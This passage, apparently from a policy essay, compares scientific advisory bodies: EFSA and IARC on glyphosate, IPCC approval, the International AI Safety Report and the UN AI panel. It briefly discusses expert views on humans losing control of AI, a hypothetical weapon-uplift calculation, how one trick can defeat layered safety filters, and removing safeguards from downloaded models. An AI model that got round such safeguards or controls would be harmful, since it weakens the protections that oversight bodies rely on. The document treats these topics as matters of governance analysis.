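In *EFSA's (un-)scientific opinion*, the campaign group PAN Europe called EFSA's work a copy of the German assessment and the manufacturers' dossier. Critics of IARC focused on Portier, who had advised the 17 members as a specialist but was not one of them. He also worked with the Environmental Defense Fund, as Alberta Farmer Express reported in *EU food safety watchdog hits back in glyphosate safety row*. The trade publication FarmingUK called him an "activist scientist" in *EU responses to letter from anti pesticide scientist surrounding glyphosate risk assessment*. His affiliation is a reason to check his arguments carefully, and anyone can check those about the mouse tumours against the published counts.

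There is stronger evidence of undisclosed influence by a company. In 2025 a journal retracted a much-cited review from 2000 that had found Roundup safe. According to Food Safety Magazine, emails that emerged in lawsuits showed that Monsanto employees may have helped to collect the data and write the paper without acknowledgement. The company may also have paid the authors. The retraction doesn't show that the mouse studies, whose original reports EFSA had examined, were wrong. But it does show a weakness in IARC's rule of admitting only public evidence, which excludes secret data more reliably than undisclosed authorship.

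Confidentiality can also keep outsiders from checking an agency's work. In 2017 Portier said he had found eight significant tumour results that the EU's agencies had missed. EFSA defended keeping to the companies' original analyses. Whoever was right, the dispute was possible only because an outsider had detailed data to reanalyse. In 2019 an EU court ruled that EFSA should not have withheld company cancer studies on glyphosate, and since 2021 EU law has required it to publish most such studies early in an assessment.

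### Later reviews

Neither body has changed its position. The European Chemicals Agency also decided in 2022 that glyphosate did not warrant a cancer classification. *Carcinogenic effects of long-term exposure from prenatal life to glyphosate* (2025) reported a large rat study by an Italian institute that found cancers at doses EU agencies had considered safe. The Chemicals Agency reviewed the study and kept its view (Henderson, *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*).

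EPA has long considered glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer, but a federal appeals court threw out its health assessment in 2022 and the agency is redoing it. In late 2025, Kennedy's health department asked government scientists to do their own review. *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol* (Quraishi, Arroyave and colleagues, 2026), the plan for that work, again addressed hazard. In their reviews, published in November 2026, the scientists concluded that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", though the effects were generally small and did not appear in every study.

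Both sides welcomed this. Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) stressed the contrast with EPA. The blogger Health Nerd's *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026) pointed out that the review's two best human studies found no link with lymphoma. The evidence does not rule out a small risk to people who spray glyphosate for years, and gives much less reason to worry about residues in food.

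### Two questions about an AI model

A government could ask an advisory body whether an AI model can help someone make a weapon, which is a question about hazard. If testers found that novices completed a difficult laboratory step 30 percent of the time with the model and 20 percent without it, the answer would be yes. The government could instead ask how much releasing the model would raise the chance of an attack, which is a question about risk. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If half of them use the model and it raises their chance of success by half, the yearly chance of an attack rises from 0.2 percent to 0.25 percent.

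Both answers can be correct and still point to different policies. A ministry that has only the hazard finding might ban the model, while one that has only the risk estimate might see a rise of 0.05 percentage points in the annual chance of an attack and allow the release. But if an attack would kill a million people, that rise means 500 expected deaths a year, which may justify expensive safeguards. If an equally capable model is already free to download, the release adds almost no risk, though the hazard is unchanged.

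The risk question can also be too narrow. If each developer compares its model only with those already available, each release may add little risk, while ten releases together add a lot. An institute whose mandate covers only the next release will miss this. Governments can therefore change the advice they get by changing the mandates of their AI institutes, without replacing any of the experts.

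Risk is also much harder to estimate for AI than for pesticides. EU governments tested more than 10,000 food samples for glyphosate between 2012 and 2014 and found residues in 6.3 percent of them. Nobody can sample would-be attackers like this, so any figure, including my 20 groups, is mostly a guess. Advisers may prefer the hazard question because they can test it, but they still have to decide what conditions count. Testers may switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do, much as toxicologists give mice very high doses. A developer can fairly object that customers never use the model in that state, but the objection fails if people can download the model and remove the safeguards.

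Restricting a panel to public evidence and giving it confidential access would also both have greater drawbacks in AI. Pesticide makers must submit standard safety studies before they can sell a product, so even IARC could use public summaries of confidential work. AI developers face far weaker requirements in most countries. An AI panel that admitted only public evidence would mostly see what developers chose to publish. One with confidential access would see more, but outsiders could not check its conclusions, and a developer that gave access voluntarily could withdraw it.

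A panel could reduce both problems by reviewing the confidential evidence and publishing the counts. Anyone can rerun both tests on the mouse table above, which doesn't show how to make glyphosate. An AI institute could likewise publish how many people attempted a task, how many succeeded with and without the model, and which safeguards were on, while keeping the dangerous instructions secret.

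## The IPCC: governments approve the summary line by line

Before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a report, government delegates go through the summary line by line with the scientists who drafted it, and a sentence goes in only when no government objects. By contrast, governments had no say in the wording of IARC's verdict on glyphosate, and those that disliked it could only dispute it afterwards.

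The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988 to assess what researchers know about climate change. It does no research itself. Instead, three working groups of unpaid scientists review the published literature, one covering the physical climate, one impacts and adaptation, and one cutting emissions. Each group now writes a volume of more than a thousand pages per assessment. The panel finished its sixth assessment in 2023.

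### Who controls which step

Governments decide whether to commission an IPCC report and when it is due. They elect the bureau, the senior scientists who run the assessment, and approve an outline of chapter titles and topics. Delegates fight over the outline because it serves as the report's mandate. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck) describes oil-producing countries objecting to the term "fossil fuel" at this stage. Governments and organisations then nominate authors. The bureau chooses among the nominees for expertise and for a spread of regions and disciplines, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), which presents the IPCC as a model for AI researchers. In August 2025, the IPCC appointed 664 authors from more than 100 countries for its current assessment.

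After that the scientists write on their own. Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments again on the draft summary. The authors must answer every comment, and the 2014 volume on cutting emissions received more than 38,000. At the end, governments "accept" the full volume as it stands but "approve" the roughly 30-page Summary for Policymakers line by line. The scientists also write a longer Technical Summary, which governments don't edit.

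The IPCC's secretariat in Geneva mostly organises meetings. Each working group has its own technical support unit, whose staff work closely with the authors, manage the drafts and comments, and help assemble the summary. A scientist from a developed country and one from a developing country usually co-chair each group, and the developed country's government normally hosts and funds the unit. Hughes argues in *The Politics of Approval* that funding a unit gives a government inside knowledge, useful contacts and a more attentive hearing when its delegates speak.

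A host government could try to pressure the unit's staff, much as MAFF's officials softened SEAC's paper on beef. It would struggle to hide this, because other governments read the drafts, the authors put their names to the text and the IPCC publishes the review comments. Losing funding is a more practical danger. In February 2025 the US government kept its delegates away from the session in Hangzhou and cancelled the contract for the unit supporting the group on cutting emissions, which NASA's chief scientist, Katherine Calvin, co-chaired.

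### How a sentence gets through

An approval session lasts about five days and usually runs overnight at least once. The chair projects the draft on a screen and opens one sentence at a time. Delegates propose changes, and the authors judge whether each change fits the underlying chapter. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they join the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many are, the chair sends them to a contact group, which can run for days. The chair closes a sentence when nobody else asks to speak. If no wording satisfies everyone, governments can delete the passage or record the disagreement in a footnote.

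Unanimity is hard to reach. If each of 100 delegations independently had only a 1 percent chance of objecting to a given sentence, nearly two sentences in three would need negotiating. In practice, a few delegations do most of the objecting. Hughes found that the EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 percent of the interventions reported from the three working group sessions of 2021 and 2022. Many countries send only one delegate, who cannot attend two contact groups at once.

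Authors have some leverage too. Delegates dislike seeing their country named in a footnote. In Madrid in 1995, the Saudi delegation objected to text that a huddle had settled without it, then withdrew the objection when it faced being the only country named. De Pryck cites the philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 synthesis report, on how delegates nearly deleted a paragraph about climate justice but became more cooperative once the authors threatened to resign.

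Governments often object that a sentence is "policy-prescriptive". The IPCC aims to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, so authors may describe what would follow from a choice but may not recommend one. In the draft that authors brought to the 2014 session in Berlin, scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C cut global emissions by 40 to 70 percent by 2050. Several developing countries called these numbers prescriptive and wanted them removed, while some developed countries replied that the numbers only described the scenarios. The numbers stayed, and the authors added the cuts for less ambitious targets, which was probably an improvement because readers could then compare several goals.

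### Berlin, April 2014

Delegates from 107 countries had come to Berlin to approve the summary on cutting emissions. Their governments were also negotiating the treaty that became the Paris Agreement, and the hardest question in those talks was how much each country should do. The existing treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, set targets only for developed countries.

The authors had sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups, because income explained emissions better than any other indicator they assessed. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), some developing countries objected that the World Bank's categories had nothing to do with climate, and that sorting countries by income at one moment ignored history. They also expected negotiators to use the summary in the treaty talks. The authors replied that dividing the world into developed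 and developing countries would hide the poorest ones, whose emissions remain low.

A contact group argued about this for three days. On the last day the authors offered to keep roughly the same groups and use the word "income" only in a footnote on method, but several countries still refused. The plenary then agreed to delete four figures, three based on income groups and one on regions. The contact group could not agree on replacement text either. Many delegates opposed the terms "developed countries" and "developing countries", and the authors thought "some other countries" was uninformative, so the related paragraphs were deleted too. One country asked to keep references to the chapters containing the deleted material, but China, India, Saudi Arabia and others opposed this, and the references were also removed.

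The section on international cooperation, which the economist Robert Stavins had drafted with a colleague, fared worse. The plenary reached it at about ten on the last Friday night. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, Stavins (2014) describes a contact group that had two hours to find acceptable text. Several of the delegates, perhaps most, were their countries' treaty negotiators, so they were judging research on agreements they were negotiating themselves. More than once, one or two countries were enough to remove a sentence. The group deleted almost 75 percent of the text, and the plenary approved the rest at about three in the morning. In *Understanding the IPCC*, a follow-up in *Resources*, Stavins added that governments had cut passages for conflicting with national positions, without questioning the validity of the science.

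The working group's three co-chairs replied in *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (IPCC, 2014) that the authors had agreed to the final text, which they called scientifically credible. That is a weak defence, because at three in the morning the authors' main alternative was to have no section at all. The co-chairs' better point was that governments had not changed the Technical Summary or the chapters. Some of the authors also published the deleted figures in *Science*.

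Authors in the same working group disagreed about the lesson. SEI's *Political implications of data presentation* summarises an article by Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who argued that shielding the summary from governments would probably make it less relevant to policy. They wrote that government approval distinguishes the IPCC from many technical reports. Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. According to PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), he thought the IPCC had to find a way to assess climate policies in its approved summaries or risk losing relevance.

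Both camps have a point, and their positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Governments can endorse findings on warming and the cost of solar power without also judging their own treaties. De Pryck cites researchers who want to move the most controversial political questions into a separate process that governments don't control. This would have spared Stavins's section, though not necessarily the income groups, which the authors needed to describe who emits what.

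Developed countries also treated categories as bargaining positions. Bose (2022), in *IPCC*, reported that the United States and Germany objected to the terms "developed" and "developing" when the next summary on cutting emissions came up for approval in 2022. Approval is also one of the few stages where poorer countries can push back. Hughes found that 14 countries supplied 60 percent of the people who drafted the summaries for the last two assessments, and that the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied 34 percent.

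De Pryck (2021), in *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, studied how governments approved the 2014 synthesis report, which combined the three volumes. De Pryck concludes that they reached consensus on the document as a whole, which contained many separate compromises, rather than on each statement. A delegation may let an unwelcome sentence pass because it got its way elsewhere. Approval of the report therefore doesn't mean that every government supports every line.

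### Do the findings come out too cautious?

*Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (Brysse et al., 2013) argued that climate scientists tend to lean towards less alarming estimates because they value restraint and fear being called alarmist. It pointed to several trends that IPCC reports had underpredicted, and one of its main examples was sea level. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, which it considered too poorly understood. In 2013, with better modelling of land ice, the range became 26 to 82 centimetres. The 2007 summary disclosed the omission, but anyone who copied only the numbers would have dropped the caveat, much as British ministers dropped Southwood's warning about BSE.

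The authors left out the ice before any government saw the text, so removing the approval step would not have helped. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, an article co-written by a lead author of the IPCC's chapter on health, blames the long rounds of review, partly because authors respond to critical comments by avoiding clear statements. Governments can also influence authors in advance. According to De Pryck, authors check draft statements for governments' "red lines", which can lead them to censor themselves.

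Studies of the IPCC's confidence wording give weaker support. In 2019 Salvador Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted the confidence terms in the 2013 volume on the physical climate, found that the average was only "medium", and took this as a sign of conservatism. A count of words cannot establish that, because an average of "medium" is too low only if the statements turn out to be right more often than the word implies.

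Governments have tried to soften the wording. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried and failed to weaken "very likely", which means a probability of at least 90 percent, in the finding that greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most of the recent warming. At another session that year, governments got the certainty of one statement lowered, and an author reportedly walked out. In 2023, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Saudi Arabia blocked a line naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change.

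Some evidence suggests that government approval can improve the summaries. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with final versions of eight summaries from 2007 and 2014. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reports that most summaries became longer and clearer and gained examples, apart from a few large political deletions. Comparing versions cannot show what authors left out of the first draft, and a longer summary is not always better. The 2022 summary on cutting emissions grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make it harder to use.

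Governments have also approved findings that some of them disliked. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit before it passes a given temperature. *Changing climate change* describes how the IPCC scientists had expected opposition and prepared their chapter for it. The budget was among the last things the delegates approved. In 2021 every government in the session, Saudi Arabia included, accepted that human influence on warming was "unequivocal".

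The IPCC has also projected too much warming. In 1990 it projected about 0.3°C a decade if emissions kept growing as usual. The world warmed by about 0.2°C a decade over the next 25 years, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than the IPCC had assumed.

This evidence suggests that scientists sometimes understate risks that are hard to quantify, and that the statements governments remove are mostly about who is responsible and which policies worked. Greater independence from governments would do a lot to prevent these removals but much less to correct the scientists' understatement.

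### The 2010 review

The IPCC's most embarrassing error overstated the danger of climate change. Its 2007 volume on impacts included a claim, with no sound basis, that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim was in the full report, which governments accept without line edits, but not in the summary. After the error became public, the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures.

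In its August 2010 report, the council asked for stronger management, open criteria for selecting participants, clearer rules on literature outside scientific journals, and consistent use of the terms for uncertainty. It also found that the 2007 summary on impacts expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence, which is the opposite of least drama. The council made a modest suggestion about approval, that governments send written comments before the session, and left the line-by-line procedure in place.

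The IPCC acted on the review fairly quickly. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, in October 2010 it adopted new rules on uncertainty, on unpublished and non-journal sources, and on correcting errors. In 2011 it created an executive committee and adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy, and it finished responding in June 2012. The policy covers the panel's authors and officials. It doesn't address the conflict that Stavins described in 2014, because government delegates are supposed to represent their governments' interests.

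### What approval buys

The case for approval is that governments find it hard to dispute a text they have already accepted, so negotiators can start from an agreed set of facts. The summaries feed directly into the treaty talks, and campaigners use them as evidence in court. In its July 2025 opinion on states' climate obligations, the International Court of Justice noted that the participating states agreed that the IPCC's reports were the best available science. The international biodiversity panel, IPBES, copied the approval step, but the UN panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, do not have one.

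Approval commits governments less than this suggests. Twelve countries attached reservations or conditions when they accepted the full 2014 report in Berlin (Raman 2014, *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report*). In October 2018 the United States approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming but had the minutes state that approval did not imply endorsement of all the report's findings. Two months later it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to let the annual climate conference "welcome" the report. All four could have blocked the summary but did not, so their IPCC delegates apparently had less power to object, or less interest in doing so, than their treaty negotiators.

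Politicians may also not know what their government has approved. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, a 2025 study, found that British MPs underestimated how soon global emissions needed to peak, although British delegates had agreed to the summary that gave the date.

Approval also does not bind the next government. The United States accepted the word "unequivocal" in 2021 under President Biden. In 2025 Wright's energy department commissioned its own report from five authors, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the country out of 66 international organisations and treaties, including the IPCC and the climate treaty it serves. American scientists still take part, because a group of universities nominated authors when the government did not. But by leaving, the United States gives up its power to object to individual sentences, so a government that wants weaker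 text does better to stay, as Saudi Arabia has.

Governments can also disagree about when reports are due. Countries in the Paris Agreement review their progress every five years, and the next review ends in 2028. The EU and many small island states wanted the working groups to finish in time for it. China, India and Saudi Arabia resisted, arguing that a rushed schedule would make it harder for scientists from developing countries to contribute. That is a fair concern, since their governments and universities have fewer people to spare, but a report that misses the review loses much of its influence even if its text is unchanged. In *Delays and Disagreements*, Merner (2025) criticized the Hangzhou session for weakened scientific language as well as delay. The governments still had no agreed timeline when they met in Lima that October, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections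 from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*, so the 664 authors began work without an agreed finish date.

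## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Scientists review the published research on the most capable general-purpose models, government nominees comment on the drafts, and the report contains no policy recommendations. Unlike at the IPCC, governments don't approve the text, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say. Bengio is a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award and has often warned that people could lose control of AI.

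### The rules of February 2024

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The countries attending agreed to support a review of the science, and Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it. The UK government published the review's rules on 1 February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). In a government press release that day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, ministers cited the IPCC as an inspiration.

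Under the report's rules, the chair has final authority over its scope, writers and wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, with nominees from the EU, the UN and the countries invited to the Bletchley summit, meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides. Members who still object to the near-final version can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The writers must explain where and why experts disagree, and they may not make policy recommendations.

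The secretariat sets up the panel with the countries concerned and recruits writers. It also compiles the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits, and advises the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. Most of its staff work at the UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, supplied 2 of the 10 named staff for the January 2025 report and 5 of the 14 for the 2026 one.

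MAFF's officials softened SEAC's paper on beef at this same stage. Like MAFF, the science department has two jobs. It runs an institute that tests AI for dangers, and its ministers want more people to use AI. But an official who wanted to remove an alarming sentence from this report would have to persuade Bengio, and the writers would probably notice. There is no sign that anyone has tried, but outsiders cannot easily check because the rules don't require the secretariat to publish drafts or the panel's comments.

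The UK government, which sponsors the report, has overstated the report's independence. The government's web page for the first full report, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, states that industry and government had no influence over the content. But government nominees and more than a dozen companies commented on the drafts, and the same page says the writers included feedback where needed. The rules prevent governments and companies from vetoing content, but not from influencing it.

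It is unclear which rules apply now. The 2024 procedures cover only the interim report and the first full one, and call for a review of the rules before any further reports. In July 2025, with the second full report under way, the UK government's accompanying notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), added a new panel list but no new rules. The chair's authority seems to have continued in practice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give him "ultimate responsibility" for the second report, but also write that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content. These statements conflict only if the chair and the writers disagree, and the 2024 rules would settle such a dispute in the chair's favour, if they still applied.

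### Three reports and two updates

| Report | Date | Experts | Who nominated the panel | Appendix of dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, EU, UN | Yes, two entries |
| First full | January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, EU, UN, OECD | No |
| Second full | February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, EU, UN, OECD | No |

*The OECD is a club of mostly rich countries that produces economic research and statistics.*

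The interim report took six months and was ready in time for a summit in Seoul. In a closing note to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), Bengio explained that he had deliberately excluded private companies to avoid conflicts of interest. The exclusion wasn't complete, because Japan had nominated Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer, to the panel. Bengio also acknowledged that companies did much of the relevant research and invited them to submit evidence for the next report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu all reviewed drafts of the first full report. In 2026, OpenAI joined the reviewers and Zhipu was no longer among them.

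Writing on the first full report ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in late January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which far outperformed earlier models on difficult tests of programming, science and abstract reasoning. In his own note at the front of *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) told readers that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended, and admitted that he was one of many experts who had until recently thought one of the results out of reach. An IPCC author could not add such a note to an approved summary without going back to the governments. The note also shows that the main text had aged in less than two months.

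The team then published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025. Its members had argued that AI was moving too fast for a single annual report, according to the Transformer article *Yoshua Bengio*.

### The recorded dissents

Both dissents in the interim report came from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He thought the tone was "excessively negative". He warned that readers might conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice. He also wanted later reports to cover regulation and the effects of AI on education, democracy and the spread of information. He called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), Seoighe, the deputy head of Ireland's research funding agency, described himself as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts, so he may not have been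 speaking only for himself.

The next report opened with a new statement that AI helps people and organisations be more effective in most applications. That may have been a response to Seoighe, though Bengio's team could have added it anyway. The report did not give human rights assessments their own section.

Neither full report has an appendix of dissents, although the rules also allow dissents in footnotes. The writers may have dealt with the objections, or few government nominees may want to be the only person named as disagreeing, as happens with footnotes at the IPCC. The panel's comments would show which explanation is right, but they are not public. Unlike the panel, the writers have no way under the rules to record disagreement.

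### How the reports describe disagreement about loss of control

In the interim report, Bengio and the other contributors listed humanity losing control of AI among the worst possible outcomes, and wrote that experts had "no consensus" on how likely it was or when it might happen. They attributed much of the disagreement about such risks to different expectations about how fast AI would improve, what precautions society would take and how well those would work. This explanation is useful to a ministry because it can check some of those expectations against events.

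The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 records agreement that the models of the time could not cause a loss of control, but experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and some thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe.

That tells a ministry more than "unlikely" would, but the report does not give the number of experts who held each view. Suppose the experts who think it implausible put the chance at 0.1 percent, those who think it likely at 60 percent, and those in between at 5 percent. If the three groups are equally large, the average estimate is about 22 percent. If they make up 80, 5 and 15 percent of experts respectively, the average is about 4 percent. Any count would depend on whom the chair asked, but he could have polled the report's 96 contributors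 anonymously with little effort.

The 2026 report took a step in this direction by using OECD scenarios and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

### What the chair added and dropped

Bengio wrote in 2024 that he wanted the next report to cover the environment and the "AI divide" between countries in more depth. The January 2025 report had sections on both, as well as on bias, privacy, copyright and market concentration. The 2026 report dropped all six sections and narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It added sections on human autonomy and ways to make society more resilient.

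Bengio and colleagues explain that the change followed extensive consultation and avoids duplicating the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI. This division of labour is reasonable, but it depends on readers consulting both. The 2026 report contains little about pollution or copyright, which doesn't mean the risks in those areas are small. The change also went against Seoighe's request for more on society and rights.

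The narrower scope did not simply reflect Bengio's own concerns. The 2026 report dropped the section on market concentration, but when it came out, Bengio told Transformer that the use of AI to create monopolies or entrench politicians gets less attention than it deserves.

### Which governments backed it

Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department sat on the panel for the interim and first full reports. In July 2025 the UK government's official panel list (*International AI Safety Report*) still included Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published that November, still had 30 countries on the panel. By 3 February 2026 the United States was missing from it. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to back the final one.

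The Commerce Department did not explain why. President Trump had ordered the US to withdraw from the IPCC and other international bodies the month before, so the government may have objected to the whole exercise rather than to anything in the text. The government's comments on the drafts, if published, might show which it was.

The report appeared anyway, with nominees from China, India, Saudi Arabia and 26 other countries still on the panel. The United States could only leave, whereas in the IPCC it could have held up the summary sentence by sentence. Its departure mostly reduced the report's prestige, since many of the leading AI developers are American.

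Backing the reports also commits the other governments to very little. Both full reports carry a disclaimer that they do not represent the views of the governments that supported them. Since late 2025 the team has stated that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and endorses no policy. This probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to stay on the panel, but it also lets ministers ignore the findings without contradicting anything they have signed.

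### Uses in policy

Britain asks panel members to promote the findings in their own countries, and it had the summary of the first full report translated into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. Bengio's team presented reports at the Seoul and Paris summits and timed the 2026 report for the summit in India. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) reproduces the findings on an official website and credits the Australians who contributed. These uses fit the report's stated aim of serving as a common reference, but none of them shows that it changed a government's decision.

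The report's vocabulary has spread further. Bengio's team used the phrase "evidence dilemma" in February 2026, and the UN's panel took it up that July. This is weak evidence of influence, because Bengio co-chairs the UN panel.

### The ban on recommendations

The sponsor asked for a report without policy recommendations. Bengio wrote on his website, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, that the interim report made none, "as requested". This rule protects the scientists from being asked to weigh costs they know little about, a protection Phillips wanted for scientists advising on BSE. It also makes the report easier for governments with very different policies to support.

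In practice, the line between explaining evidence and giving advice is blurred. The 2026 report describes how developers can combine several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Suppose one filter stops 90 percent of dangerous requests and another stops 80 percent. If their failures are unrelated, only 2 percent of requests get past both. If the same trick defeats both, up to 10 percent do. Scientists can explain this without telling anyone to use two filters, but most readers will take it as advice. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, for example, said the report recommends layering multiple approaches.

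Critics of the ban can argue that the writers should at least compare policies. The interim report left out how regulation might affect the pace of AI development, which a ministry deciding whether to regulate would want to know. Without breaking the ban, the writers could set out the likely consequences of, for example, mandatory testing and voluntary commitments, as SEAC did with the options for beef on the bone. But there is still little evidence on what such policies achieve.

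### Criticisms of the circle and the sponsor

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) is the most detailed critique, based on an expert workshop held after the interim report. It calls the report the most significant step yet towards a global understanding of advanced AI's risks, but lists several limits. The report left out systems such as facial recognition, which already affect many people, and covered risks but not benefits, which many countries care about at least as much. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The report also relied on published sources, with no way to use confidential data.

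They also complained that Britain had set the procedures unilaterally and given the chair full editorial control. The British government says the chair and the panel agreed on the procedures. Both may be right, if Britain wrote the rules and the panel accepted them later. The members probably had little part in drafting the rules, since the government published them on the same day it announced the panel.

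The criticism about the small circle of writers still applies. Of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 report, only Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing group Concordia AI, listed an institution outside Europe and North America. Many of the others work at organisations that specialise in AI risk or governance, which may attract people who are already worried. Some of the critics have also worked on the report. Ng co-wrote the 2024 critique while on the report's writing team, and Scott Singer, who also co-wrote the critique, joined the team later.

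Bengio also chose people who disagree with him. Sayash Kapoor has been on the writing team for both full reports, and Arvind Narayanan has been a senior adviser throughout. They are well known for arguing that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread. The senior advisers for both full reports also included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent people warning of catastrophe.

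Pouget and colleagues did not think one body could fix all of these problems. Including more countries slows a report down, and relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out the newest evidence, much of which companies keep to themselves. They proposed two reports: a broad one from the UN, written with heavy government involvement, and a fast, narrow one led by independent scientists. The 2026 report moved towards that division, but it stayed with Britain instead of moving to one of the hosts they had suggested, which were the OECD, the International Science Council and the network of national AI safety institutes. Britain had agreed with the other countries to provide the secretariat until they found a long-term international home for the report, and it was still doing so in February 2026.

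### A strong chair or a consensus?

A report with a strong chair is clearly faster to produce. Bengio's team produced an interim and a full report within 15 months of Bletchley, while an IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. Not all of the difference is due to the chair, since an IPCC volume is several times as long as the roughly 220-page 2026 report. But the note on o3 shows that a chair can produce an update in a few weeks when nobody else has to agree.

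The effect on candour depends more on the person. Bengio has published experts' disagreements about loss of control, his own misjudgement about AI progress and a nominee's complaint about his report's tone. He also made clear that he was speaking as a researcher, not as chair, when he told Transformer that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI. But he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer AI, so his work outside the report also depends on people taking the risks seriously. Readers who doubt his views have to trust that he kept them out of thousands of small decisions about wording.

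Under the same rules, a different chair could have produced a very different report. Britain might have asked Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton but dismisses fears that AI threatens humanity's existence. LeCun would have had the same power over the scope, writers and wording, and might have given loss of control only a paragraph. The panel could have objected only in footnotes. A sponsor that appoints a chair with these powers therefore gets much of the influence that Pruitt and Wheeler got by replacing CASAC's members, with a single appointment.

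The 2024 rules do not specify who appoints the chair, for how long, or who could remove one. Britain and the participating countries agreed that Bengio would stay on for 2025, and he also chaired the 2026 report. The next summit in the series is in Geneva in June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). If the countries want a third report for that summit, they will have to choose its chair without a published procedure.

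## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Bengio also co-chairs the United Nations' panel on AI, but he has much less power there than over the International AI Safety Report, where he can settle any argument about the text himself. He is one of the panel's 40 members and shares the chair with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The UN has published far more about how it chose the panel than Britain has about how it chose Bengio, but very little about how the panel reaches its conclusions.

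### How the design changed during 2025

In September 2024, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy, to set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments and others. They left the panel's structure to later talks, which Costa Rica and Spain led.

The "zero draft" of 19 March 2025 proposed an expert committee of 20 people and an advisory committee of 40 elected by states. The next revision proposed a plenary of states, like the IPCC's, and a committee to handle appointments. Both versions gave governments a permanent role alongside the scientists. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has a single panel of 40 experts and no accompanying body of governments. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025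 as resolution 79/325.

Outside researchers had given the negotiators conflicting advice. Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to involve its member states deeply, as the IPCC does, to give the findings political legitimacy. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) put more weight on speed and frequent publication. Their more detailed plan, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would have each working group publish a report and then an update six months later, and the expert committee would build its annual report from these. The public would see a preliminary draft as soon as a working group approved it. Resolution 79/325 allows working groups but doesn't require them to publish anything, so outsiders lost a chance to compare the specialists' draft with the final text.

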